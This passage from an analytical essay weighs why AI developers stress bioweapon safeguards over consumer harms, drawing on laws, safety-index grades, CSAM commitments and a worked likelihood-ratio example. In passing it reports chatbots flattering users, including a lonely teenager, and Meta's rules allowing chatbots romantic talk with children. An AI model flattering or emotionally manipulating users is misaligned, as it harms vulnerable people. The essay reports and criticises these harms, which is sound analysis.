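| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons |
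| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Also covers CBRN weapons, and follows California's law closely after amendments |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not responding to a legal duty already in force. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections 72 days before the European duties began, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent 16 days before, and Google launched Deep Think one day before. The European law also gave developers until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply. California's law took effect seven months after Anthropic acted, and New York's will take effect a year after California's.

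But companies prepare for laws in advance. Drafts of the European code had mentioned CBRN since November 2024, and the final version appeared a week before ChatGPT agent. OpenAI and Google may have wanted their safeguards ready. That explanation is less plausible for Anthropic, which published its first policy in September 2023, before EU negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) suggests instead that voluntary policies helped to inform all three laws. The company has an interest in that account, but the dates are consistent with it.

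The laws also require something different from what the companies did. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their policies, follow them and report serious incidents. The European rules go further and require developers to reduce the largest risks, but they let the company choose the safeguards, and no law required Anthropic to build a classifier. Legal duties better explain why companies published documents than why they added protections. The Future of Life Institute observed that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI's first report of its filters, 18 days after the European duties began, fits this pattern.

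Liability explains the consumer cases better. Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta added most of their protections for teenagers after lawsuits or official inquiries. But the prospect of a lawsuit did little to make companies careful beforehand. xAI launched its companion Ani nine months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so it could have known that such a product might lead to a lawsuit.

### Reputation with governments

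Officials worry more about biological weapons than about chatbots that flatter users, and a developer that seems responsible about weapons may win contracts, access and lighter rules. The companies' work with British and American government testers supports this explanation, as do the credits they promised to the UK AI Biosecurity Lab. Google's quick response to political criticism of Gemini's images fits it too.

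Some evidence counts against the idea that developers prioritize biological risk to please governments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A company mainly concerned with pleasing officials would have accepted. xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints", yet its claims about biological filters have grown weaker. If governments rewarded such filters heavily, xAI would have had a good reason to advertise them.

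### Models that reach the same level together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have acted within 71 days of one another because their models had reached similar levels of ability. Their test results are consistent with this explanation.

Similar abilities can explain when the three leaders acted, but not why one company responded to a worrying test score by adding safeguards while another published its model. Grok 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet SpaceXAI rated Grok 4.6 below the company's own safety thresholds. Reflection published Beam's weights along with its high scores.

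### Child sexual abuse material as a check

Making child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a serious crime in most countries, as is making a biological weapon, but no single image threatens thousands of lives. If rival developers also cooperate against CSAM, their cooperation on biological weapons is weaker evidence that they are responding to the risk of catastrophe, because the seriousness of the crime could explain both.

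AI developers do cooperate on child safety. On 23 April 2024 Thorn (2024), a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other companies had adopted common principles, promising to consider child safety when they develop, release and maintain their models. A sceptical early report, 404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something*, said the collaboration had so far amounted to a white paper.

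Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) states that in the first year the companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and filed hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse material. It adds that platforms removed hundreds of models built to create abusive images, and that several leading companies filtered their training data.

Thorn also found large gaps. Ordinary filters for adult content can miss abuse material, so companies need specialised tools. Removing abuse material from the training data isn't enough either, because a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine them. Developers of open-weight models had barely used markers that show where an image came from. Search engines and model-hosting sites still made abusive tools too easy to find.

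Most of these results come from the companies themselves. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's full report on the first year (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), lists 11 committed companies, not including xAI, and states that Thorn didn't audit what they reported. Five companies, including Google and Microsoft, met their reporting duty by pointing to documents they had already published.

The answers also show uneven progress. Google said it had found abuse material while preparing training data in 2025 and had reported it. Anthropic was still setting up a system to compare its training images with lists of known abuse material, a year after making the commitment. Anthropic had less reason to hurry than some developers because its models couldn't produce images, but by then it had nearly finished a much more elaborate defence against biological misuse.

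High totals can also mislead. In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports about images and videos from the public web that it had scanned and removed before training its models. After human review, it withdrew 99.6 per cent of the reports as false alarms, leaving 4,376 confirmed cases. Amazon was right to look, but the first total greatly overstated what the search had achieved.

Meanwhile, AI-generated child sexual abuse material increased. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes such material, detected 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These figures don't show that the commitments failed, because video tools improved quickly, offenders can use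 models from developers that made no such commitments, and the totals might have been even higher without the commitments.

The companies have kept working on the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and guidance for other developers. Thorn says its advice helped get the European code to treat child sexual abuse material as a systemic risk, the same legal category as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

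Competitors can therefore adopt common safeguards against a harm far short of a catastrophe if it is plainly criminal and no respectable company wants to profit from it. Meta's conduct shows how much those conditions matter. Meta filtered criminal images out of its training data, but its rules let chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children, a lawful way to keep young users engaged. Reuters revealed those rules 16 months after Meta had signed commitments that covered sexual harms to children in general.

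One remaining difference from biology is that offenders were already using AI to make abuse material when the companies signed, whereas nobody had reported an AI-assisted biological attack when Anthropic activated ASL-3. The CSAM case can explain why rivals agree on a forbidden category, but not why three of them spent money on a danger that was still hypothetical.

### Grades and research papers

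Individual cases may give a distorted picture because scandals get more attention than quiet work. Two broader measures cover both kinds of harm. The first is the Future of Life Institute's index, for which experts graded companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026, before Fable 5 launched and the Hugging Face break-in became known.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
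|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind got similar grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms, and Anthropic did at least as well on current harms as on the other two. If companies reserved most of their care for catastrophic risks, they should do much worse on current harms. Meta and xAI fit that pattern better. All five did badly on existential safety, which has the highest stakes and concerns whether a company has a credible plan for controlling far more powerful AI.

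Companies with better grades for risk assessment also tend to have better grades for current harms, which is some evidence that carelessness in one area predicts carelessness in another. When the grades are converted to numbers, their correlation across all nine companies is about 0.6, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. But nine companies is a very small sample. The same experts also graded both domains, so their general impression of a company could have influenced both grades.

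"Current harms" is also a poor measure of consumer failures, because it includes standard safety tests, watermarks, privacy and military work as well as incidents such as the Raine case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a B for risk assessment and lower grades for current harms, C+ and C- respectively. Six months later, their risk assessment grades had fallen and their current harms grades had risen. The institute had added two indicators to the current harms domain by then, so the shift in grades is not reliable evidence that the companies' priorities changed.

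Published research is a second measure. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks.

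Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems of products already in use, such as misinformation, medical advice and persuasion. Six of about 1,500 papers concerned behavioural problems such as sycophancy and addictive design, and none of the six covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. The period ended a month before the GPT-4o update, so the figures suggest that developers had studied emotional harm very little before it became a scandal.

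But universities hardly did better. Of their nearly 3,600 papers, 16 were on behavioural problems, which is also less than half of 1 per cent. Academics don't sell chatbots, so the profit motive can't be the whole reason for the neglect. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers lack data on how people use these products because companies don't share it. That could explain the universities' low number, but the companies have less of an excuse.

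The study also doesn't count papers on biological weapons, so it can't show that companies studied those weapons more. It leaves out system cards, where developers report much of their biology testing, and its keyword search would miss a paper that described flattery in other words. It measures only what companies published, and much of the work on both kinds of harm happens in private.

### Is biology a convenient risk?

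Some critics think companies stress dangers that suit them. Strauss and colleagues argue that developers' disclosures concentrate on malicious users and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use, which may be just as great. They were writing about misuse in general, but their argument fits biological attacks well, because the attacker is a stranger and the company appears as the public's protector. When a chatbot flatters a lonely teenager, the company's own product is to blame, and perhaps its business model.

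Warnings about biology can also serve as advertising, as high virology scores do. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts accused companies of "safety-washing", or presenting their products as safer than others when they differ little on the largest risks. Another complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test. The institute adds that no company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship models it graded, though a developer that constantly talks about novices with bioweapons might be expected to check whether its latest model helps them.

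Many people who don't sell chatbots also worry about biological weapons risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a poll by the Institute for Security and Technology of over 100 people who work on national security, 70 per cent of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two or three years. The poll is modest evidence about today's models, because the question combines present and future risk and security specialists may be inclined to see threats. Researchers from several universities have also warned that developers often release specialised biology models without basic safety assessments.

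*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports RAND's more measured view that the risk is potentially catastrophic but manageable. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Many of the nine measures RAND recommends concern laboratories, public health and access to biological data, so AI companies deserve no special credit for them.

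In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that between December and August it had disrupted five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support bioweapons development. According to Bettelheim and Owens, two involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them. Such work can have peaceful aims, and Anthropic said it was hard to determine intent. It did not claim that the cases showed an imminent threat from Claude, and a company trying to exaggerate the danger would probably have claimed more.

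Anthropic also argued, based on these cases, that developers need to keep data to spot misuse. In the same month, it let eligible customers use Claude Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which is in tension with that argument.

The critics give good reasons why companies would find it convenient to talk about biology more than about addictive products, but those reasons don't make the biological danger smaller. Concern about higher stakes and convenience would lead companies to act differently only when precautions against biological misuse become inconvenient, as they did for Anthropic in June 2026.

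### How much the evidence should change a reader's mind

Some of this evidence looks impressive but barely helps to choose between explanations. Suppose a reader considers two explanations equally likely. On the "stakes" explanation, a developer takes precautions because an attack could be catastrophic. On the "convenience" explanation, it takes them when they are cheap and improve its image. Real companies probably have both motives, but treating them separately makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

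The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the chance if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither. To update, the reader multiplies the odds by the ratio. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Evidence about one developer | Chance if "stakes" is true | Chance if "convenience" is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "stakes" afterwards |
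|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 50% |
| It adds a cheap bioweapons filter | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| It blocks most biology questions and turns away paying customers | 40% | 10% | 4 | 83% |
| It relaxes a costly safeguard before the replacement is ready | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 71% |

The cheap filter is the most likely of the three events if the developer cares about the stakes, but it changes the reader's confidence in that explanation by only 5 percentage points, because a company that cared only about its image would probably have added the filter too. The broad block is much less likely under either explanation, but it changes the reader's confidence far more, because a company that wanted only convenient safeguards would rarely choose it.

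Counting each company as separate evidence can make weak evidence look strong. If five developers each add a cheap filter, and each filter is 1.2 times as likely if higher stakes explain the difference as if they don't, the combined ratio for five independent decisions is 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5. That raises the probability of the stakes explanation from 50 to 71 per cent. But if four of the developers copied the first, or all five took the same advice, the other four filters add very little. This is a real problem for the biological safeguards of 2025, because developers had shared advisers and guidance.

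The result also depends heavily on how the reader interprets the most informative case. Anthropic's broad block let it sell Fable 5 to everyone else weeks or months sooner than it could have with a precise classifier. A reader who thinks this made the block fairly convenient might put the chance of such a block under "convenience" at 25 per cent instead of 10. The ratio for that row then falls from 4 to 1.6, and after all three pieces of evidence belief in "stakes" ends at 49 per cent, almost exactly where it started.
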